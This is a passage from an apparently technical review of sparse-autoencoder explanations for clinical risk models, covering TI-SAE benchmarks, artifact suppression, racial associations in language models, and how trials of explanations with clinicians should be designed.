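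One feature combines urea, creatinine and urine output. A language model labelled it "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (oliguria is low urine output), and the odds of death were about five times as high when it was active. Other combinations make less sense, such as a feature for acid in the blood that also includes a type of insulin, perhaps because diabetic patients often have both.

### Training the selector

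The dictionary describes what the activations contain, which may include much that the model never uses. In the second stage, Yeo and colleagues keep the model and the dictionary fixed and train a selector to find the windows that matter for each prediction. For each candidate window, the selector receives its position, width and activity, the feature's variables, and how often staff measured them. The selector also receives the model's summary of the patient. It then gives the candidates weights that add up to 64.

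Training compares the model's original logit, z_model, with its logits for three reconstructions. One uses only the selected windows (z_keep), one leaves them out (z_drop), and one uses a larger pool of active windows (z_full). The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(z_{\text{keep}}-z_{\text{model}})^2+0.1\,\max\big(0,\ 0.5-c\,(z_{\text{full}}-z_{\text{drop}})\big)$$

where c is 1 if the model predicts the outcome and −1 if it does not. The first term favours selections that reproduce the prediction on their own. The second favours selections whose removal weakens it.

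Suppose the model's logit is 0.41, a risk of 60%. If the selected windows alone give a logit of 0.35, the first term is 0.0036. If the full pool gives 0.40 and the reconstruction without the selection gives 0.20, the difference is 0.20 and the second term adds 0.03. The second term reaches zero once the logit without the selection falls to −0.10, a risk of 47.5%.

### Faithfulness on five models

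Yeo and colleagues converted the selected windows into scores for individual measurements and compared them with other methods. Besides attention weights and integrated gradients, these included four methods for time series:

- TSR, from Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, scores each time step, then each variable within it, and multiplies the two.
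- Dynamask, from *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021), fits a separate mask over times and variables for each prediction.
- TimeSHAP, from Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, extends KernelSHAP to sequences.
- WinIT, from *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021), adds up a measurement's effects on predictions over a window of time.

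The table gives AOPC with nearby values as replacements, averaged over three outcomes and two datasets.

| Method | Discrete | Pretrained | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | – | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| TSR | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
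| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

TI-SAE has the highest average on four of the five models. Across three outcomes and two datasets, those four models give 24 comparisons, and TI-SAE comes first in 18. On BAT it leads only for predicting death, and on the discrete transformer it trails slightly for predicting long stays.

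TI-SAE's lead also depends on what replaces the measurements. The next table compares TI-SAE with the best other method under each of the three replacement strategies.

| Model | Nearby value | Deletion | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 0.086 vs 0.063 | 0.197 vs 0.191 | 0.092 vs 0.100 |
| Pretrained | 0.076 vs 0.054 | 0.071 vs 0.069 | 0.071 vs 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 vs 0.062 | 0.118 vs 0.143 | 0.099 vs 0.098 |
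| BAT | 0.043 vs 0.037 | 0.074 vs 0.100 | 0.038 vs 0.071 |
| STraTS | 0.016 vs 0.071 | 0.067 vs 0.252 | 0.015 vs 0.106 |

When the test deletes values, TI-SAE leads on two of the five models, both by small margins. When the test replaces values with the median, TI-SAE leads on one, by 0.001. The median test probably favours integrated gradients and TSR, because Yeo and colleagues gave both a median baseline. Still, the claim that TI-SAE is the most faithful method on four of the five models holds only when the test replaces values with nearby ones.

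### The failure on STraTS

On STraTS, TI-SAE is only slightly better than random. Dynamask may be the best method there, since its detailed results average about 0.090, although the study's main table lists 0.034.

Yeo and colleagues trace the failure to how their version of STraTS updates its activations. Most transformers add each layer's output to the existing activation. This version averages the two:

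$$h \leftarrow \frac{x+h}{2}$$

If a layer produced the same output for every measurement, adding that output to the layer's input would preserve the difference between the activations for creatinine and temperature, but averaging the two would halve it. After eight rounds of averaging, less than half a percent of the difference would remain. TI-SAE relies on these differences to identify which variables a feature uses.

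The averaging may not be part of the intended design. Tipirneni and Reddy describe the usual residual connections with layer normalization. Yeo and colleagues also used four layers instead of the original two, which would make any averaging worse.

To test their explanation, they retrained the model with addition and normalization in place of averaging. For death in MIMIC-III, TI-SAE's AOPC rose from 0.015 to 0.044. This supports the explanation, but TSR (0.050), integrated gradients (0.048) and attention (0.046) still scored higher. An engineer would need to check that a model keeps its variables distinct before using TI-SAE on it.

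The choice of layer matters for the same reason. On the pretrained transformer, AOPC for predicting death in MIMIC-III ranged from 0.029 at the last layer to 0.216 three layers earlier. The values for the chosen layers exactly match the final results, so the researchers seem to have picked the layers using the results they report. They also tuned the other methods.

### Which parts make it faithful and which make it readable

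Yeo and colleagues removed parts of TI-SAE one at a time, using the discrete transformer and the task of predicting death in MIMIC-III. Plausibility is the AUROC for agreement with SOFA, the organ-failure score.

| Version | AOPC | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Full TI-SAE | 0.149 | 0.756 |
| No time windows | 0.145 | 0.777 |
| No organ-system penalty | 0.184 | 0.734 |
| No limit on variables per feature | 0.061 | 0.629 |
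| Ordinary TopK SAE, no selector | 0.023 | 0.487 |
| Ordinary TopK SAE, modified selector | 0.155 | 0.568 |
| Selector on raw activations, no dictionary | 0.038 | – |

The time windows, the most distinctive part of the design, add almost nothing to faithfulness, and the organ-system penalty seems to reduce it. An ordinary SAE does as well as TI-SAE once it has a selector, although the researchers had to give that selector extra information about the variables.

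The special design makes the features easier to interpret. With the organ-system penalty, 91.9% of features have at least two variables from the same group, compared with 36.9% without it. Without the windows, features stay active almost evenly across the 48 hours, so a reader can't tell from an explanation whether kidney function declined early or late. The ordinary SAE was even harder to interpret. For one patient, its top ten features all activated for every patient, and their labels included both "stable vital signs" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors" (drugs that raise blood pressure), which contradict each other.

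The selector matters most for faithfulness. Ranking windows by activity or by gradient times activation, instead of using the selector, lowered AOPC on the discrete transformer from 0.086 to 0.037 or below. Both rankings did worse than TSR on all five models.

### How closely the training resembles the test

TI-SAE's lead therefore depends on a selector whose training objective looks much like the faithfulness test. The first term of the selector's loss corresponds to sufficiency and the second to comprehensiveness, which AOPC averages. Attention, integrated gradients and TSR have no such training. Dynamask optimises a mask against the model's predictions, but separately for each patient.

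*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that a valid score can lose its validity once researchers build methods to maximise it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* by wrapping a text classifier in a program that detects incomplete texts and changes the classifier's confidence on them. On film reviews, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based explanations, although the predictions and explanations did not change. Even random explanations reached 0.65.

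TI-SAE can't exploit the test in this way, because the model it explains stays fixed. Two other facts suggest that its scores don't come only from the training objective. The same selector trained on raw activations reached only 0.038, so the objective alone is not enough. Also, training removes features from a reconstruction inside the model, while the test changes measurements in the record and reruns the whole model, so a selection that worked only because of reconstruction errors would probably fail the test.

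The results for the different replacement strategies support the same conclusion. When training drops a feature, the reconstruction moves back towards the average activation for each variable. This is closer to replacing a measurement with the median than with a nearby value, yet TI-SAE's advantage almost disappears in the median test.

In a second test, Yeo and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and measured the change in predicted risk. Removing the 26 highest-ranked features changed the risk by 0.170, compared with 0.099 when they removed features in random order. The selector learned from almost the same operation, so this result mainly confirms that its training worked.

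Synthetic records with a known rule would provide more independent evidence. Ismail and colleagues tested explanation methods on such data and found that the methods causing the steepest falls in accuracy were usually the worst at identifying the inputs that carried the signal, so a high AOPC could also be misleading.

### Plausibility

TI-SAE's plausibility results are weaker than its faithfulness results. It has the highest AUROC only on the discrete transformer, at 0.593. TSR leads on HyMaTE (0.625) and BAT (0.608), and WinIT leads on the other two models.

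Scores vary widely between outcomes, which the averages don't show. On the discrete transformer, TI-SAE scores 0.756 for death in MIMIC-III but 0.312, well below chance, for long stays in MIMIC-IV. In the second case, it ranked normal measurements above severe ones. This may not be an error, because a model could reasonably use normal measurements to predict a short stay.

The researchers gave up some faithfulness for plausibility. They used a layer of the pretrained transformer with an AOPC of 0.091 instead of the one with an AOPC of 0.216, whose plausibility was close to random on several tasks. Doctors may prefer the resulting explanations, but an engineer looking for faults would have reason to examine the rejected layer.

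### New patients and new training runs

Yeo and colleagues also applied the discrete transformer, dictionary and selector from MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV without retraining. They used only admissions from 2014 onwards because the two datasets share some patients. For predicting death, the transformer's AUROC barely changed (0.861 to 0.864), and TI-SAE's AOPC fell from 0.149 to 0.130. AOPC fell further for integrated gradients (0.086 to 0.045) and TSR (0.088 to 0.046), although neither method is trained. *TimeSAE*, which presents another SAE-based explainer for time series, also reports that many explanation methods are sensitive to shifts in the data.

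Not all of the dictionary carried over. The number of features the SAE never selected rose from 26 to 440 of the 1,280. Both datasets come from the same hospital, so the test covers a change of period but not of hospital.

Across three random seeds for training TI-SAE, 77% of matched features shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% for random matches. However, the matched features' activations across patients were only moderately correlated (0.41). The 77% is not directly comparable to the 21% agreement in FlatASCEND, which compared directions in the activations.

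Shared variables are also weak evidence that the features reflect the model. Dictionaries for different models agreed on variables just as often, in 78% to 88% of matches, but the correlation in activity fell to between 0.11 and 0.25. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the groupings come largely from the data. A feature that combines urea and creatinine may therefore reappear in every dictionary because the two rise together in patients, regardless of how the model uses them.

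The selector is more stable. When the researchers retrained it on a fixed dictionary, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.87, and about 83% of its top 64 features stayed the same. AOPC for the whole method averaged 0.140 over three seeds, slightly below the main run's 0.149.

### Clinicians' ratings of labels and written explanations

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each feature's label from the feature's main variables, its association with death and examples from up to 20 patients. Four clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and no label received a 1.

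The clinicians saw much the same information as the language model, so the ratings show that the labels summarise that information well, but not that the prediction depends on the named condition. Some labels were too specific. For example, the variables in the "cardiogenic shock" feature could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock. Agreement on individual labels was only fair.

The researchers then had the same language model write two short explanations for each of 50 predictions. One used the top five TI-SAE features with their labels and descriptions, and the other used the 75 measurements that integrated gradients ranked highest. Both included the full table of values. The clinicians compared the two versions, and so did GPT-4o, acting as an automated judge.

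| Question | Clinicians: TI-SAE / gradients / tie | GPT-4o: TI-SAE / gradients / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Better at identifying clinical concepts | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| More useful for deciding what to do next | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
| Closer to the analysis it was based on | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

The first question favours TI-SAE because it asks for concepts instead of lists of abnormal values, and only the TI-SAE version started from named concepts. Clinicians also often disagreed with each other, and on the first question their agreement was barely above chance when ties counted as answers. The last question measures only whether the text matches its source, so it does not test whether the source is faithful to the model.

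Much of TI-SAE's advantage came from the labels. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels and descriptions but kept the variables, time windows and values, GPT-4o preferred TI-SAE on the first question in 24 cases and integrated gradients in 23. When they added back a summary of how each feature behaves across patients, still without a label, GPT-4o preferred TI-SAE in 31 cases and integrated gradients in 19.

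They also had the language model group each patient's integrated-gradients measurements into concepts before writing the explanation. GPT-4o then preferred the integrated-gradients explanation in 39 of 50 cases. A fluent summary of ordinary attribution scores can therefore beat the feature dictionary on the quality it was built to provide. The dictionary's remaining advantage is that its labels refer to fixed features, so an engineer can check a label against other patients, which isn't possible with a summary written for one case.

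## Whether the explanations help auditors and clinicians

Clinicians compared TI-SAE's explanations with text based on integrated gradients and said which they preferred, but they made no medical decisions. A useful explanation should help an auditor, such as an engineer checking a model before a hospital adopts it, find more faults or correct them more successfully. It should help a doctor make better decisions, including when the model is wrong.

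Most of the evidence on auditing comes from clinical notes instead of tables, and the trials with doctors mostly tested explanations that don't use SAE features.

### Suppressing formatting artifacts in discharge notes

A model can learn from the layout of a note as well as its content. If a ward with sicker patients uses a template with many line breaks, the model may learn to predict higher risk from line breaks. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use an SAE to find such artifacts and suppress them during fine-tuning. Their method, CAST, uses 49,832 MIMIC-IV discharge notes to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. About 3.7% of the notes belong to patients who died in that period.

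Mu and Chen trained SAEs with 8,192 features on two clinical encoders, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer. A language model labelled each feature three times from the ten passages that activated it most. CAST suppresses a feature only if all three labels describe it as unrelated to death and as an artifact of formatting or of the removal of names and dates. Only about half of the features labelled as artifacts at least once met this standard. CAST then subtracts the artifact features from each activation, the same edit as in delta mode. Mu and Chen froze the layers before the edit and fine-tuned the later ones, which had to learn to predict death without the artifacts.

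The suppressed features respond to line breaks, semicolons, tick-box notation and the placeholders that MIMIC uses for names and dates. The placeholders in particular have nothing to do with the patient's health, because they come from preparing the dataset.

The table gives AUROC for ordinary fine-tuning, for fine-tuning after deleting the artifacts from the text, and for CAST with two types of SAE.

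| Encoder and layer | Fine-tuning | Artifacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

CAST improved AUROC significantly in four of the eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, three of them with ClinicalBERT. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative when deaths are rare, never improved significantly. The F1 score improved significantly in five comparisons with a 50% cutoff for every model, but in none when each model used the cutoff that worked best on validation data. The F1 gains therefore seem to come mostly from a shift in the risk estimates and much less from better ranking of patients. Each result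 comes from a single training run.

Mu and Chen emphasise better calibration, which means that predicted risks are closer to the actual frequency of death. They measure it partly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. CAST improved this score in seven of the eight comparisons, with a best result of 0.051. But giving every patient the average risk of 3.6% would score about 0.035, which is better than any model in the study. Training gave deaths a heavy weight, which tends to raise all the risk estimates. Rescaling the outputs could probably correct this without an SAE.

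Deleting artifacts from the text worked almost as well as CAST in one of the four settings and worse in the other three. An SAE could still be useful for finding artifacts, even if an engineer then removes them by simpler means.

CAST also scores each remaining feature's contribution to a prediction with gradient times activation. On 30 notes, these scores had an average rank correlation of 0.976 with the effect of removing the feature, so they are a good guide to what influences this model. The labels are less reliable. One feature that pushes predictions towards death is labelled "COPD exacerbation" (a flare-up of chronic lung disease), but its example passage is "temp > 101.5, worsening pain, / drainage". That looks like the standard list of reasons to call the doctor after going home, so it may be template text that CAST failed to suppress. The feature in the study's appendix that pushes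 predictions most strongly towards death responds to a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding. An auditor who read only the labels could miss the first problem, but the example passage gives a reason to investigate it.

The models kept similar accuracy on MIMIC-III, but those notes come from the same hospital. Removing local artifacts should help most at a different hospital, and Mu and Chen list testing at one as future work.

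### Racial associations

Auditors may also want to know whether a model treats patients differently because of their race. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for this in two general-purpose Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They ran MIMIC-III discharge summaries for Black and white patients through the models and trained a probe to predict race from the features of public SAEs. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, yet the most predictive feature alone had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

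That feature responds to "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responds to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. The researchers had to supply race labels to find the feature, but they didn't have to think of cocaine or prison in advance.

They then raised the feature's value while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising features for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 in the larger one. The models' written reasons never mentioned race.

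The size of this effect should be interpreted cautiously because Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with police, so raising it may have introduced the idea of violence directly, without the model drawing any conclusion from race. The experiment shows that the model's activations link race and violence, which is worrying, but it doesn't isolate the effect of race.

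Removing the feature worked well in a simple task. The models wrote 500 short case descriptions for each of three conditions, and the researchers counted how many of the invented patients were Black.

| Condition | Model | No change | Prompt warning against stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
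| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Some of the drop could come from the SAE's reconstruction error, because the researchers replaced the activations with the edited reconstruction.

The realistic tasks used 100 to 437 cases each. Each case had two versions that differed only in the patient's stated race, and the model had to decide whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain relief. Race changed the answers significantly in all five combinations of task and model. The largest gap was 0.51 on the logit scale, for fibroids, enough to raise a 30% probability of "yes" to about 42%. Removing seven to nine race-related features had no effect on the gap in three of the five combinations. It reduced the gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Removing features in five layers at once did no better. A one-sentence instruction not to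 make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five combinations, although it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that, in realistic tasks, race is spread over many features and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, removing race completely would also remove medical information. In these tasks, they found the bias by editing the text and comparing the outputs, which requires no SAE. The SAE helped by showing which other concepts the model associated with race.

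### Dictionary features for medical coding

Many systems that automatically assign ICD codes to clinical notes explain each code with label attention, the weight the model gives each token when it assigns that code. The highlighted tokens can look absurd. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) show a case where the word "and" supports the code for an infected surgical wound. They trained SAEs on the last layer of a coding model for MIMIC-III notes and found that a feature for poor wound healing was active at that word. The activation for "and" contained information from the surrounding words.

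The method uses label attention to choose the tokens and SAE features to explain them. It linked 91% of highlighted stop words, such as "and", to the right code, compared with 61% using raw activation values and 37% using a random encoder. The test was generous, because it counted a match if the code was among the top ten for any highly active feature.

The gain in faithfulness was tiny. Removing the SAE features of highlighted tokens lowered the probability of the top code by 0.837, compared with 0.834 when the tokens were removed completely. The probabilities of all other codes changed by a total of 2.57, compared with 2.64.

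The human evaluation was similarly weak. A physician and a medical scientist in training, both collaborators on the study, saw five tokens with their surrounding text. Four strongly activated the same feature, and the experts had to find the fifth, which they would do 20% of the time by guessing. They found it for 49% of features from one type of SAE and 56% from another, compared with 45% for the raw numbers and 44% for the random encoder. With 100 questions per method, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so neither SAE is clearly better than the random encoder.

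Metzger and colleagues cite a medical-coding study as evidence that SAEs explain such models better than label attention. The experts in that study did not evaluate label attention, but a medical language model did the same task for all methods. It found the odd token for 58% of label attention's codes and for 46% and 44% of the SAE features. SAEs may better explain what the activations contain, but these results do not show that coders would understand the explanations better. The study also didn't test whether coders corrected more errors or worked faster with them.

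### Glyph and hypotheses about patients

Peng and colleagues argued that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to patients who had abdominal CT scans. Separate models encoded the scans, the radiology reports and the laboratory results. SAEs split these encodings into 4,285 features, 627 of them from laboratory data. The researchers then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses one to four years later.

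Of 604,185 pairs of features and diagnoses, 4,463 pairs, involving 397 features, remained significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The researchers then applied the same models and SAEs to other patients without retraining. In a separate group from the original site, 69% of the associations replicated, and 74% did so at a second site. At a third site, in another state, they could test only scans and reports, and 55% replicated.

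Many associations reflect general illness. After Holland and colleagues adjusted each one for ten related features and for age, sex, race, weight, smoking and alcohol use, 27% remained at the original site. For a feature for ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, 14 of 68 associations remained. For a laboratory feature for nitrogen waste in the blood, which is closely related to the invented patient's high creatinine, 8 of 11 associations with kidney diagnoses remained.

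The feature with the most associations comes from the scans and has no clear meaning. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses before adjustment and 52 afterwards. It often appears in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but that doesn't explain its predictions. It could represent an unknown sign of disease or a mixture of known ones, and radiologists can now examine the scans that activate it.

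The features also improved predictions based on published risk markers. An AI agent screened 342,647 papers and found 411 markers that the team could test. Adding ten Glyph features per diagnosis to these markers raised the average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.774 on 21 diagnoses. A closer comparison than the published markers alone would be those markers plus ten raw laboratory values, selected in the same way from the same hospital's data.

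These are hypotheses about patients and do not show what a hospital's risk model uses. Even strong associations can mislead. Features for abnormal cholesterol were not major predictors of heart disease in this cohort, possibly because so many patients took statins. The dictionaries also had gaps, such as the lack of a single feature for protein loss in urine, a standard measure of kidney disease.

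### From notes to serialized tables

Of these four projects, only Glyph uses structured data, and only for its laboratory features. The techniques are easy to apply to such data, since an engineer can train an SAE on serialized records, label the features, subtract some of them and fine-tune the later layers.

The labels need to come from the same kind of data as the predictions. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature publicly labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart-valve replacements in clinical notes. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, report that interpretations learned on one medical text collection remained useful on others, but all the collections were prose. People can also disagree about a label. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a feature for chest pain, troponin and a change on the heart tracing, which one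 doctor might call a heart attack and another unstable angina.

If software writes every row with the same template, line breaks and headings are the same for every patient, so a model cannot use them to tell patients apart. It can still learn other artifacts from which tests staff ordered, which units a ward uses or how a database fills in missing dates. Antal and colleagues' feature for diagnoses dated 1 July is one such artifact.

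Simpler alternatives are also stronger on tabular data. Race may be a single field that an engineer can change or delete, and the engineer can fix a wrong unit by converting it. An SAE would have to find problems that these edits miss, such as a pattern of missing tests that reveals which ward a patient is on. Deleting the ward field would leave that pattern in place. Suppressing the SAE feature for the pattern might remove its effect on the model, but could also remove useful information, because doctors order tests for medical reasons.

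None of the work on clinical notes shows whether an auditor with a feature dictionary finds more faults in a table-based model than one who edits fields and checks attribution scores. The comparison should also include the cost of training an SAE on a large language model, which Metzger and colleagues estimate at $1,000 to $4,000 in rented computing, or over $10,000 when researchers try several settings.

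### Clinicians' decisions with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for clinicians, from a randomized trial of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

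Each participant assessed two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions. MDedge reports that a ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six AI cases, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. About half of the participants also received explanations based on the X-ray images. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

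| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model (interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is compatible with no benefit or a moderate one, but not with a full recovery.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An engineer might have recognised this fault at once, but the clinicians had to diagnose a patient while considering a confident prediction. The explanations did not prevent most of the harm from the biased models.

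Other work on images also finds little extra benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions alone, and 88.5% with predictions plus highlighted regions. The last increase was not statistically significant.

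A named feature such as "low bone density" might be easier to question than a coloured patch on an image heat map. That is a reason to test feature-based explanations, but there is no comparable trial showing that they do better.

### Acceptance, accuracy, error detection and time

Studies of explanations for tabular data often measure whether clinicians accept advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before surgery. Each worked through six cases in each of three conditions, in varying order. They saw the system's result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, or the result with both a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice more when they had the clinical explanation than in either other condition. Acceptance also rose with trust, satisfaction and usability ratings.

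Accepting the model's advice more often is an improvement only if the advice is right. In an invented example, doctors make a yes-or-no decision about 100 patients, and the model is right about 80 of them. Doctors who reject the model's advice choose the other answer.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 80% | 95% | 85% |
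| Wrong advice rejected | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| Overall acceptance | 74% | 94% | 74% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 78% | 82% |
| Accuracy if the model is right only half the time | 65% | 52.5% | 77.5% |

Doctors accept the model's output most often when they see the persuasive explanation, and their accuracy rises because the model is usually right. But with this explanation they catch only 10% of the model's errors, and at a hospital where the model works poorly they would do better without it. The informative explanation doesn't change how often they accept the output, so a study that measured only acceptance would miss its benefit.

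Real studies can miss this problem if they include only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did so to keep the experiment short, and notes that wrong advice could have different effects. *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* tested explanations of an Alzheimer's classifier's predictions for five patients, all of whom the model had classified correctly. Experts agreed with both the prediction and the reasons in 71% of responses, with only the prediction in 14%, and with neither in 15%. Because every prediction was correct, the study couldn't measure whether the experts would have caught a wrong one.

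Some evidence suggests that the explanations might not help. In a thesis on a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients need a hospital bed, Orlowska reports that clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, although only 50% of its predictions were correct. If every clinician judged the same cases, at least 36% of their decisions followed a wrong prediction. The explanations included Shapley values and two other methods. The evidence is limited, since *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a paper from the same project, involved only ten clinicians.

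Explanations also take time to understand. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that some clinicians need substantial time to understand a model. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists praised SHAP's coloured bars for giving a quick overview, though one of them first needed to know what a SHAP value was. Feature-based explanations may take longer, because a doctor has to understand what each feature means, which fields activated it and how it changed the risk. Some of XNNTab's predictions involved dozens of features, far more than a doctor could check during a ward round.

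### Why fluent text can persuade without being faithful

A language model can turn a list of scores into a paragraph that is much easier to read, but the paragraph can hide mistakes in the scores. Suppose an attribution method wrongly ranks creatinine above troponin for the invented patient. The language model might write that poor kidney function makes it harder to survive heart damage. This is medically sound, so the doctor agrees with it. If the method had ranked age first, the language model could have written an equally sensible sentence about frailty.

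The doctor can judge whether the sentence is medically true, but not whether the risk model used creatinine, because the writer may have supplied that link from medical knowledge. Even a faithful summary of the scores would not help if the scores were wrong.

Ratings of such text are therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model wrote from SHAP values for heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, one heart specialist liked a SHAP plot because it matched "what I would have guessed at first glance". An explanation can be plausible in this way and still be wrong. ChatGPT's judgments in the Alzheimer's study have the same weakness,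 since it could draw on its own knowledge of the disease.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care doctors and people without medical training diagnosed skin lesions from images, according to Digital Health Insights. They received an AI prediction either alone, with an explanation written by a language model, or with pictures of similar conditions. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the written explanations increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and that people often found vague reasons more convincing. The doctors resisted wrong advice better than the others did, and performed best with the prediction alone.

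Vague reasons may persuade because they give the reader nothing to check. "The overall clinical picture suggests high risk" fits almost any sick patient, but "creatinine of 159 mg/dL lowered the risk" contains an obvious error. If a language model rewrites the specific statement as the vague one, the explanation becomes more pleasant to read but loses the detail that could have exposed the error.

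### What a fair trial would compare

A trial of feature-based explanations should use one language model and one set of serialized records, so that all clinicians see the same predictions and errors and only the explanations differ.

| Group | What clinicians receive | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | The patient's fields | Accuracy without AI |
| Prediction | The fields and the risk estimate | The effect of the prediction itself |
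| Field scores | The prediction and the five most influential fields | The benefit of a simple explanation |
| Features | The prediction and the five most influential SAE features, with their labels and source fields | The added benefit of features |
| Shuffled features | The same layout with features from another patient | The effect of having any explanation |

The last group is a placebo control. If shuffled features help as much as real ones, clinicians are responding to the presentation rather than the content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a similar control in ten cases, shuffling the links between patient information and its contribution to an insulin dose without telling the doctors.

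If the trial presents explanations as text, the same language model should write all of them at the same length. Much of TI-SAE's advantage with its automated judge came from its labels, so comparing polished feature descriptions with a raw list of fields could mostly measure the quality of the writing.

The explanations should also pass a deletion test before the trial starts. Otherwise, a poor result could mean either that clinicians can't use faithful explanations or that these explanations weren't faithful.

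The cases need to include both ordinary wrong predictions and ones caused by a consistent fault, such as the ward that records creatinine in different units. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* offers a useful design, in which every participant saw correct, incorrect and missing advice about antidepressants with each type of explanation. For high-stakes decisions, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* included dangerously high or low doses in a physical simulation, where nobody could be harmed.

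Clinicians should record their own estimate before seeing the AI's. HospiMedica reports that people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations first. Recording clinicians' estimates before and after the advice also shows whether it changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. The main results should be clinicians' accuracy, reported separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong, the share of AI errors they catch, and the time per case. Preference and trust can be secondary measures.

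In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the margin of error for the effect of explanations on biased predictions was about five percentage points. A trial with the same design would need more than 4,000 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 2.3 points. More cases per clinician would reduce that number, and a trial looking for a larger benefit could be much smaller.

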